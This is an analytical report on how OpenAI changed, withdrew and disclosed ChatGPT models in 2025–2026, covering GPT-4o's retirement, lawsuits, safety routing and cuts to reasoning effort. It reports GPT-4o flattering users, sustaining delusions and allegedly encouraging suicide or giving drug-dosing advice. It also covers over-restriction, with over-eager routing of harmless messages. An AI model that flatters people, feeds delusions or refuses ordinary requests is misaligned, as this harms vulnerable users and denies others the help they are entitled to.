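The restored version was still sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, an article based largely on a Wall Street Journal report. Researchers told the Journal that all chatbots are sycophantic to some extent, but that GPT-4o was particularly so. The Decoder cited SpiralBench, a test that uses long simulated conversations with suggestible users, but gave no scores.

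The same article suggests why undoing one update was not enough. OpenAI researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. If they did this before April, users' preference for agreeable answers was already influencing the model before OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal.

Over three weeks in May 2025, just after the rollback, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet. Antena 3's *Compania OpenAI a fost dată în judecată pentru omor din culpă* describes the case, citing a New York Times report. Brooks later sued OpenAI. If his account is right, the restored model could also sustain a delusion for weeks.

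The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, and The Decoder reported that most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the world's most popular chatbot, so it would probably make up most of such a collection even if it were no worse than its rivals.

### Removed in August 2025, then restored

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. In its release note, the company called GPT-5 the new default and said it combined "the best of our previous models". Paying users could choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI didn't mention in the note that the older models would disappear, and it hadn't given a date for GPT-4o's removal in any earlier entry in the Model Release Notes. Enterprise and education customers were due to get GPT-5 later, so they presumably kept the older models a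 little longer.

Many users complained that GPT-5's answers were colder and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later said it restored the model because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Advance notice would have let the first group test their prompts on the new model while they still had the old one, but it would have done little for those who preferred GPT-4o's style.

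OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o, but only for paying users. Altman then promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever decided to retire the model, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

The Decoder describes the August removal as a first attempt to get rid of GPT-4o after reports of users' psychotic episodes became public. Those reports may have been one reason for the removal, but OpenAI didn't mention them in its own account. The company also removed other older models from the menu that day, so it may mainly have wanted a simpler product.

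At a livestreamed Q&A in October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He still promised to keep it available to paying adults. By then OpenAI was sending some sensitive messages from GPT-4o users to other models.

### A warmer GPT-5

In mid-August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer in response to complaints about the model's manner. The company announced the change and gave examples of the new tone.

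However, the announcement was easy to miss for anyone who followed model changes through the Model Release Notes, which have no entry for the new tone or for GPT-4o's return. The next entry after the launch of GPT-5 is for a revision of the Model Spec on 12 September.

OpenAI claimed in the notice that sycophancy had not increased, but it gave no scores and didn't describe its tests. The sycophancy scores it had published when GPT-5 launched were for the earlier version. The addendum to the GPT-5 system card has safety results for the 15 August version, presumably the warmer one, but OpenAI published them at least seven weeks after the change. The August notice therefore meets the first two of the three standards set out earlier, but not the third.

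### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said complaints about the loss of GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities and support for creative work.

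The 0.1 per cent figure understates GPT-4o's popularity because it is a share of all users, including free users who couldn't choose the model. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users. The Decoder estimated that the figure could amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

*Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal, reported another reason for retiring GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's account of the report, OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and would rather move people to safer models. In its public post, OpenAI promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when", but did not mention sycophancy or harm to users. Both reasons could be true, since falling use makes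 it easier to withdraw a model that a company already wants to replace.

If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI spent the six months after GPT-4o's return offering paying customers a model that its own officials considered difficult to make safe. OpenAI could argue that these customers had chosen GPT-4o and that a second sudden removal might have hurt them too. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide one night in April. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides.

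More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement, one of which called for Altman to be retired instead. A Syracuse University researcher who analysed posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o found clear emotional attachment to the model in about 27 per cent of them. The posts came from people campaigning for GPT-4o, so attachment was probably less common among its other users.

The retirement was also incomplete. Until 3 April, business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it through the API. ChatGPT's voice and image features continued to run on separate models with a similar base.

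### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Theirs was the first of the lawsuits that California later grouped together. On 6 November, two legal groups filed seven more suits, four over suicides and three over psychological injury. The lawyers in those seven suits then petitioned for all eight to be handled together. They wrote in the petition, which is attached to the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), that every case alleged harm connected with GPT-4o in or after April 2025.

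The withdrawn snapshot was in use only from 24 to 29 April. The table compares those dates with the plaintiffs' allegations. Its dates come from Antena 3 and the petition, except for the date of Adam Raine's death.

| Person and age | Alleged harm | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Suicide | Died on 11 April 2025, before the update |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Delusions, then suicide | Came to believe in April that the AI was conscious; died in August |
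| Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusions | Three weeks in May |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Suicide | July |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Suicide | August, after a month of conversations about it |
| Joshua Enneking, 26 | Suicide | In or after April |
| Hannah Madden, 32 | Psychological crisis needing emergency care | In or after April |
| Jacob Irwin, 30 | Psychological crisis needing emergency care | In or after April |

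Only Ceccanti's account clearly begins in April and could overlap with those few days. His wife said that he had used ChatGPT for years without trouble before then. He died more than three months after OpenAI withdrew the snapshot. The suits are therefore mainly about GPT-4o in general, and at least four of the eight people came to harm, or were still coming to harm, after the rollback.

The lawyers also wrote that all eight cases involve "the same version" of ChatGPT. The model in all eight was called GPT-4o, but OpenAI served at least two snapshots under that name in April alone. Which snapshot was in use could matter at trial if a claim depends on how sycophantic the model was on a particular day. It matters less for the other features the plaintiffs criticise, such as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and constant availability, which didn't depend on the April update.

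Some plaintiffs blame an earlier change of model. The Shamblin family alleges that the harm followed ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19, alleged that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use but began giving him information about doses and combinations after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court*.

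Other suits can't be only about GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, began discussing Stoic philosophy with ChatGPT in January 2026 and died by suicide on 22 April. His parents say that on 30 March, more than six weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, he asked it directly about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Theirs was one of three suits reported that October in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The same month, eight states sued OpenAI over its safeguards for vulnerable users, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*.

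### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition and coordinated twelve cases, the original eight and four later ones. Some reports gave the number as thirteen, but he excluded one because the court had no confirmation that the lawyers had given proper notice. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge could be assigned. The Judicial Council of California, which oversees such assignments, has since ordered the coordination, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs.

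Murphy decided only that the cases had enough in common for one judge to manage them. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published the petition in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and stressed that its descriptions of the deaths and injuries are the plaintiffs' own.

One coordinated case concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself in August 2025. Soelberg's estate has also sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed that suit to continue alongside the state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death and whether it caused Soelberg's suicide were not necessarily the same question, and he did not decide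 either one.

Courts may have to settle several legal questions before they reach the evidence on GPT-4o. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists some that were still open in May. One is whether ChatGPT counts as a product, since product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In a case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. Judges may also have to decide whether constitutional free speech protection covers a chatbot's answers.

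OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. In its response to his parents, it blamed, among other things, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The number of lawsuits doesn't show whether GPT-4o caused any suicides. ChatGPT had about 800 million users in late 2025. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year for reasons unconnected with ChatGPT, 80,000 of its users would die this way each year, and some would have talked to it about suicide beforehand. To estimate GPT-4o's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different models, or the same kinds of conversation before and after an update.

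Chat logs can provide stronger evidence in an individual case because they can show whether the model encouraged someone, discouraged them or changed its behaviour over time. OpenAI's records could show which snapshot gave each answer. A court would still have to decide whether the person would have come to harm without those answers. But advice can be dangerous whether or not anyone acts on it, so OpenAI had good reason to correct such answers without waiting for proof that they had caused a death.

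### How much notice users get before a retirement

OpenAI gave users more warning of later retirements than it had in August 2025, though the periods still varied widely.

| Model | Announced | Removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | With the launch of GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
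| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 | By 24 November 2026 | Due on 23 December 2026 | About a month |

Giving users fifteen days is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of "plenty of notice". GPT-4.5 users got twice as long, and organisations using GPT-4o in custom GPTs got about nine weeks. OpenAI gave falling use as its reason for retiring GPT-4o, rather than a safety concern that would explain the short deadline. It also said GPT-4.5 and o3 both had limited usage, but didn't explain why o3 users got three times as long as GPT-4.5 users.

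The Model Release Notes do not always give advance warning either. They first mention the retirement of GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, the day it took effect, although OpenAI may have given notice elsewhere.

The planned retirement of GPT-5.6 has drawn complaints similar to those of August 2025, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) reports that hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol. Some users said GPT-6 condensed their texts too much and lost nuance, while others found the older model more reliable for cybersecurity. This time, paying users can compare the two models for a few weeks before they lose the old one.

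## Sensitive conversations sent to other models, September and October 2025

In late September 2025, paying users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that newer models were answering some of their messages. OpenAI had begun testing a safety feature in ChatGPT's router. The company had described the plan in a blog post more than three weeks earlier but didn't tell users when the switching started.

When GPT-5 launched in August, the router chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model. It broke for part of launch day. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" and promised to make it clearer which model was answering each query.

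When ChatGPT's safety routing detected a sensitive or emotional subject in a message, it could pass that message to a model that OpenAI considered better suited to the subject. Each switch applied to only one message, so a single conversation could contain answers from several models.

### The announcement and the start of the switching

On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. It gave signs of acute distress as an example. The software developer Reece (2025) quoted the passage on his blog the same day.

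According to an account quoted in *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025), the switching first happened on the night of Thursday 25 September or early the next morning. Bellan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that testing began that weekend. Either way, the announcement came at least 23 days before the rollout.

OpenAI published no release note when it began testing the routing. Its ChatGPT release notes for 25 and 29 September described a daily briefing feature, parental controls and shopping, but not routing. The notes first mentioned it on 3 October, about a week after users had noticed it. Someone who noticed a change of tone on 26 September could have found the plan on OpenAI's blog, but nothing confirming that it was in effect.

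By 28 September, Turley had confirmed the test on X. In the post, quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics.

The Decoder treated this as an extension of the September plan, which it described as a safeguard for acute distress. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because OpenAI had offered acute distress only as an example. But readers of the September post would probably have expected the router to switch models during a crisis, not whenever a conversation became emotional.

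### What the interface showed

Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked. The Decoder reported that users otherwise received no notification. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* warned that the model could change without the user noticing.

Some users reported seeing signs of the switch. In an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user said that answers were labelled "GPT-5 used" while the menu still showed GPT-4o. In another, *There’s been no official announcement, no consent*, a subscriber claimed to be getting GPT-5 more than 90 per cent of the time and said its name appeared under the answers. If these reports are accurate, the interface identified the replacement model for at least some people, but only after it had answered.

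Asking ChatGPT which model it was using was a poor substitute for a clear notice, because users had to suspect a switch before they would ask. The question was also a new message, so the router might send it to a different model from the one that wrote the previous answer. Turley promised only that ChatGPT would name the active model, which might not help someone trying to find out which model wrote an earlier reply.

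Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn the routing off. In March 2026, OpenAI added a setting to turn automatic switching between Instant and Thinking models on or off, but didn't say whether this affected safety routing.

### The dispute over rerouted messages

OpenAI introduced the router after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicidal thoughts among young users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens*. The company said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Reece thought it sensible to use the best reasoning model for mental health problems, as for any other hard problems, and regretted only that OpenAI hadn't done so earlier.

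A user could still get an answer after a switch. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models to answer sensitive questions safely instead of simply declining them, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, a reprint of Bellan's article.

There was also a good reason to override the user's choice. Some of the people most at risk might have chosen GPT-4o because it agreed with them, and might have been the first to opt out of rerouting if they could.

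Critics objected that they were paying to choose a model and not getting the one they chose. One user quoted by Nield complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "UI theater". OpenAI had restored GPT-4o in August partly because subscribers preferred its manner, so a safer answer in a different manner was not what they had selected. In the forum thread about consent, a subscriber who appeared to be a nurse objected to the idea that everyone attached to GPT-4o was mentally ill or lonely.

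Other critics said the router was reacting to harmless messages. The most detailed evidence comes from *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), in which a user called Lex examined 48 exchanges along with technical data showing which model wrote each answer. Some of the answers came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI hadn't documented.

The ordinary GPT-5 answered when Lex asked ChatGPT to "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered when Lex wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". The second message used a pet name for the chatbot but contained no sign of distress.

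This is weak evidence about the router in general. All the exchanges came from one user with an invented persona, and Lex reported no repeated trials of the pair. Earlier messages could also have affected the result. Lex was also using GPT-5 Auto, a mode in which ChatGPT chooses the model, so these exchanges don't show OpenAI overriding a user's choice of model. The forum reports about GPT-4o are more relevant to that complaint. Lex's data do suggest that affection towards a persona could trigger the router, and OpenAI hadn't told users this.

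Some false alarms were inevitable because genuine crises are rare among messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a hypothetical router detected 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of all other messages, then in a million messages it would catch 450 of the 500 worrying ones but also reroute nearly 10,000 others. About 96 per cent of the rerouted messages would be harmless. OpenAI published no actual detection rates for its router.

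Routing could also miss people in danger. A message may seem harmless without context from the user's earlier conversations. OpenAI later developed "safety summaries", short notes that give ChatGPT this context in rare, high-risk situations.

In October, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, DIGIT reported. He planned to relax some limits and "treat adult users like adults", including by allowing erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Others thought ChatGPT was still too permissive. DIGIT also cited an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which suggested that GPT-5 encouraged people to keep using it even when they discussed harmful subjects.

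OpenAI could have answered the complaint about secrecy by clearly labeling every rerouted answer. Users would have known what had happened without being able to opt out of the protection. A label might make someone in crisis feel judged, or teach them to reword a message to avoid the router, but OpenAI didn't give either as a reason for not using one.

### The GPT-5 Instant update of 3 October

On 3 October, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant trained to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and direct people to crisis services. In a release note published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the new model handled sensitive conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking and answered faster, so the router would now use it for users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning.

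OpenAI published the test results 24 days later, on 27 October, in a blog post and an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. The addendum compares the new version with the one from 15 August. For the safety tests, the table shows the percentage of answers that other language models judged not to break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health: delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
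| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Factual questions: correct | 46% | 44% |
| Factual questions: hallucination rate (lower is better) | 49% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't have the first two tests when it launched the August version, so it ran them on that version afterwards. The test for emotional reliance checks whether a model encourages unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, for instance at the expense of a user's relationships or obligations. In one example of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them but replies that it wants to add to what people give them, not replace it.

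These scores don't measure how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Choosing cases this way also tends to exaggerate improvement. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10 per cent of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model failed, the second will pass about 90 per cent of them. OpenAI's gains probably didn't all come from this selection, since the new version also did better on the older self-harm tests.

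The 65 to 80 per cent reduction comes from separate estimates based on recent real conversations. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its desired behaviour had become 65 per cent less common in difficult mental health conversations and about 80 per cent less common in those involving emotional reliance. It also reported a 65 per cent reduction for suicide and self-harm, but attributed this to additional safeguards as well as the new model. The company didn't publish the underlying rates, so a 65 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 10 per cent of answers to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent.

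More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work by writing ideal answers, rating models or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found that the new model gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in mental health conversations, 52 per cent fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer in those involving emotional reliance.

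The clinicians' ratings are a useful check because OpenAI used its own definitions of good behaviour both to train the model and to track its performance. But OpenAI didn't say whether the clinicians who rated the answers had also helped write the ideal ones. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen between "desirable" and "undesirable" at random.

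The addendum also has no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so readers can't check OpenAI's reason for changing where the router sends sensitive conversations. It has none for the original GPT-5 of 7 August, so they can't tell whether the warmer personality introduced on 15 August worsened answers to people with delusions. It doesn't include a sycophancy test, although the two new tests cover some of the dangerous behaviour that users reported in April.

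### Announcement, explanation and test results

The two changes met the three standards for an update to different degrees.

| | Safety routing | GPT-5 Instant update |
|---|---|---|
| Announced by the time of release? | Yes, as a plan, but with no notice when it began | Yes, the same day |
| Change in behaviour explained? | Partly; OpenAI didn't specify what would trigger a switch | Yes |
| Test results published? | None for the router's accuracy | Yes, 24 days later |

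OpenAI announced the routing in a general plan on 2 September, but this didn't prevent the dispute because the company hadn't explained the change well enough for users to recognise it. Users didn't know when it would start or that friendly remarks might trigger it. A short release note on 25 or 26 September, with examples of messages the router might redirect, would have helped more.

OpenAI explained the October update much better, but users still had to trust its description until the addendum appeared. The addendum revealed two facts that would have been useful on 3 October: the new version was slightly less accurate on factual questions, and the August version, ChatGPT's default model for seven weeks, had done very badly on the hardest mental health cases.

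It's unclear why OpenAI waited. The claim that GPT-5 Instant now matched GPT-5 Thinking suggests the company already had some results when it wrote the release note. It may have wanted to publish everything together, since on 27 October it also revised the Model Spec to add guidance on delusions and mania and a section about respecting users' ties to other people. But it could have published the scores first and the longer explanation later.

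OpenAI also promised on 27 October to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Having already built those tests, it would have less reason to delay publishing the results for later updates.

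## Changes that OpenAI disclosed only afterwards

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, whether or not they were "subtle". Five weeks later, it told users that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week before, but its Model Release Notes have no entry for the deployment. The last entries before the withdrawal, dated 14 May, are for the addition of two other models to ChatGPT.

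### The o4-mini rollback

OpenAI explained the withdrawal in one sentence on 6 June. It said it had meant the snapshot to "improve the length of model responses", but its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which mark text that may break the company's rules. It didn't say how large the increase was, what kind of content was involved, or whether it had wanted longer or shorter answers.

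Whether the new snapshot made answers longer or shorter matters, because an automatic filter is more likely to flag a longer answer. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one in every 1,000 passages of 100 words. It will flag about 0.4 per cent of 400-word answers and 0.6 per cent of 600-word answers, so flags rise by half although the content is no worse. The new snapshot may instead have produced more content that it shouldn't have. Withdrawing it was sensible either way, since users lost only an adjustment to answer length.

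In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot* (2025), one user wondered whether the snapshot explained a recent problem. They had asked the model to rewrite something it had generated, and the system kept flagging the request until they abandoned the conversation. The snapshot may have been unrelated, but if OpenAI had published a notice at deployment, the user would have had a possible explanation at the time.

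Of the changes that OpenAI disclosed late, this one most clearly broke the promise. The company put a new version of a model behind a name people were already using, which is an update by any definition. It may have mentioned the deployment elsewhere, but not on the page where it announced the withdrawal. To its credit, OpenAI did announce that withdrawal, though few people would have noticed if it had withdrawn the snapshot silently.

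### Why thinking time matters

OpenAI's later undisclosed changes affected how long a model thinks. A reasoning model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, but it has fewer chances to do so when it has less time.

OpenAI lets developers set this effort directly in the API. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six levels, from "none" to "max", with medium as the default. When Willison gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same drawing task at every level, the cheapest attempt cost 0.71 cents and the most expensive cost 48.55 cents. Part of that gap comes from the price difference between the small Luna model and the large Sol model. In its system card for the family, OpenAI plots performance as a curve across effort levels instead of giving a single score.

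More thinking doesn't always help. Dubach found in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* that higher thinking settings brought fairly small benchmark gains for much more money and time, and that the strongest setting could make him less productive. Extra effort also doesn't fix some faults. Mowshowitz describes in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* a test in which Riley Goodside asked models to read "handwriting" that was random scribble. Sol reliably invented a reading, even at high effort.

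Thinking longer probably helps mostly on hard questions, so an average can hide the benefit. In an invented example, 95 per cent of questions are easy, and a model gets 98 per cent of them right however long it thinks. It gets 70 per cent of the hard ones right with the longer time and 50 per cent with the shorter. Cutting the time lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point, from 96.6 to 95.6 per cent, but raises the error rate on hard questions from 30 to 50 per cent.

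### GPT-5.2 Thinking, January and February 2026

Since September 2025, ChatGPT users had been able to choose how long a reasoning model thinks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking, Standard and Light. By mistake, it also lowered Extended, which people choose when they want the model to think longer. OpenAI did not report any of these changes in the Model Release Notes until 4 February, when it covered them all in a single entry.

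| Date | Light | Standard | Extended | Entry in the Model Release Notes that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered by mistake | None |
| 3 February | No change | Lowered again, slightly | Still too low | None |
| 4 February | No change | No change | Restored | Yes, covering all three dates |

For 25 days, users of the Extended setting got less thinking time than they had selected. OpenAI disclosed the first reduction to the Standard setting after 25 days and the second after one day. It still hasn't given the size of any of these reductions in its release notes.

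OpenAI was publishing notes about GPT-5.2 throughout this period. On 22 January, twelve days after the first reduction, it announced the system prompt edit that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. OpenAI evidently thought this change of tone deserved its own note, and reducing the time a model spends on a difficult question seems at least as important.

The delay may also have prolonged the mistake. If OpenAI had announced on 10 January that it was lowering only Standard and Light, Extended users who noticed quicker, less thorough answers would have known that something was wrong and could have reported it.

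OpenAI said it made the January reduction because users preferred faster responses. That is probably true of most users, but the evidence has the same weakness as the A/B tests of April 2025, because people notice a delay immediately but may never discover an error. OpenAI said it based the February reduction on "testing" but did not describe the tests or publish any accuracy results.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

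OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users on 9 July 2026. Within days, a user called Lentils wrote that Sol's "juice values" ("juice" is an internal name for reasoning effort) had fallen severely since release day. According to Lentils, the values for the smaller models, Terra and Luna, had not changed, so both now had larger thinking budgets than the flagship. The post, as Mowshowitz quotes it, contains no figures and no explanation of how Lentils obtained the values.

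The executive who responded was Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's newly appointed head of core products. On the morning of 12 July, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he announced changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board" and use up less of people's allowances. He didn't mention reasoning effort there. In a separate post, he said OpenAI had run "some experiments where reasoning efforts were changed" to find out why Sol was using up allowances faster than intended, and had reverted them.

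Sottiaux wrote only that the efforts had "changed". Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits and easing restrictions* (2026) called the change a brief reduction. Lentils was therefore right that OpenAI had changed the settings, and probably right that it had lowered them.

Neither Sottiaux nor Android Authority gave the size of the reduction or the share of users affected. The experiments lasted about four days at most, because Sol's release began on 9 July and Android Authority reported the reversal early on 13 July. Sottiaux addressed his post to users of Codex and ChatGPT Work and didn't say in it whether OpenAI had also changed the settings in ordinary chats. The precise juice values in circulation also deserve caution. In June, Digital Today reported a leaker's claim that the value had risen from 768 to 960 ahead of GPT-5.6's launch, but OpenAI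 had not confirmed it.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote that Sol had run one level higher than its setting for the first few days, so some early benchmark scores might need adjusting. In his account, OpenAI was correcting an error rather than cutting the model's effort. Sottiaux's statement doesn't support this, because reverting an experiment would return people to the settings they had at launch. But if Mowshowitz is right, people who tested Sol in its first week measured a stronger product than later customers received.

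Lentils suggested that the lower values were probably why Sol now felt faster. But in the same post Sottiaux listed other changes that could have had similar effects. OpenAI had made the model cheaper to run, which he expected to give subscribers about 10 per cent more use. It had also cut the amount of text Sol could handle at once from 372,000 tokens back to 272,000, because the larger limit had used up allowances too quickly. A user who noticed a difference in speed or usage could not have told which change caused it.

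Sottiaux opened the post with "No nerfing, only good stuff!" ("nerfing" is gamers' slang for weakening something). That is a strange heading for a list that includes a previously undisclosed experiment with the model's effort, even though the experiment was already over. The Model Release Notes don't mention it, and have no entries between the launch of Sol on 9 July and a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August.

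### Does thinking time fall under the promise?

OpenAI could argue that a change in thinking time is not a model update, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The company made the same distinction in February 2026, when it told developers that GPT-5.2 ran faster with the same weights. It could also argue that users had fair warning, because it wrote in its note of 4 February that it periodically adjusts the default thinking time and would continue to do so.

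The second point is weak because users who read a general warning that settings may change still can't tell whether theirs changed last week. OpenAI also published that warning only after the January and February reductions, so it can't use the warning to excuse them.

The argument about weights is stronger, but OpenAI's habit of announcing system prompt edits counts against it, and the company eventually put the thinking-time changes on the same page. Its research also shows how much settings matter. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running at maximum effort, roughly tripled its score on a series of puzzles when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material. It also produced only a sixth as much text, because remembering more let it think less about each move. Given such large effects, OpenAI can hardly treat settings as separate from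 the model people use.

OpenAI's looser wording, which covers subtle changes that meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT, leads to the same conclusion. OpenAI lowered thinking time in January because it believed people would like the extra speed, so it expected them to notice the difference.

A lasting change to a named setting should therefore count as an update. Short experiments are harder to classify. OpenAI tests new versions on small groups before launch and never promised to announce each test, so the promise arguably wouldn't cover a trial of lower effort on 1 per cent of Sol users. If OpenAI lowered the effort for everyone using Codex, even for two days, it changed the product and owed them notice. Sottiaux didn't say how many people the experiment included, so outsiders can't tell which happened in July.

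### Should OpenAI be free to experiment?

There are good reasons to let the company adjust its defaults. It has to try several balances between speed and quality to find the right one, and many users are better off with less thinking. Some of the people Mowshowitz quoted turned Sol down to its lightest settings because it was faster and still good enough. Others complained that it over-engineered simple tasks at its highest settings. Thinking also uses up subscribers' allowances, so an experiment that finds waste may benefit the people included in it.

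Announcing an experiment in advance can bias the results, because people who know that a model is thinking less may judge the same answers more harshly. If OpenAI published a separate notice for every small adjustment, users could also miss the important changes.

But these arguments support running experiments more than they support keeping them secret. OpenAI could announce that a trial was under way without saying who was in it, much as medical researchers tell patients that they may receive a placebo, and publish the result afterwards. It could also leave out anyone who has deliberately chosen a level, since those people have already told OpenAI what the experiment is meant to find out.

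OpenAI also saves money whenever it lowers the default amount of thinking, because each answer then takes less computing. This doesn't show that cost drove the January or July changes, but it gives customers grounds for suspicion when they discover a reduction themselves. A prompt notice is an easy way to address that suspicion.

Users still need notice of changes even when they have more control. On 6 August 2026, Plus and Pro users got a slider for choosing how much thought goes into each answer, as OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced. Such a control helps only if each setting keeps its meaning. In January, OpenAI accidentally gave users who had selected Extended thinking less than they had asked for.

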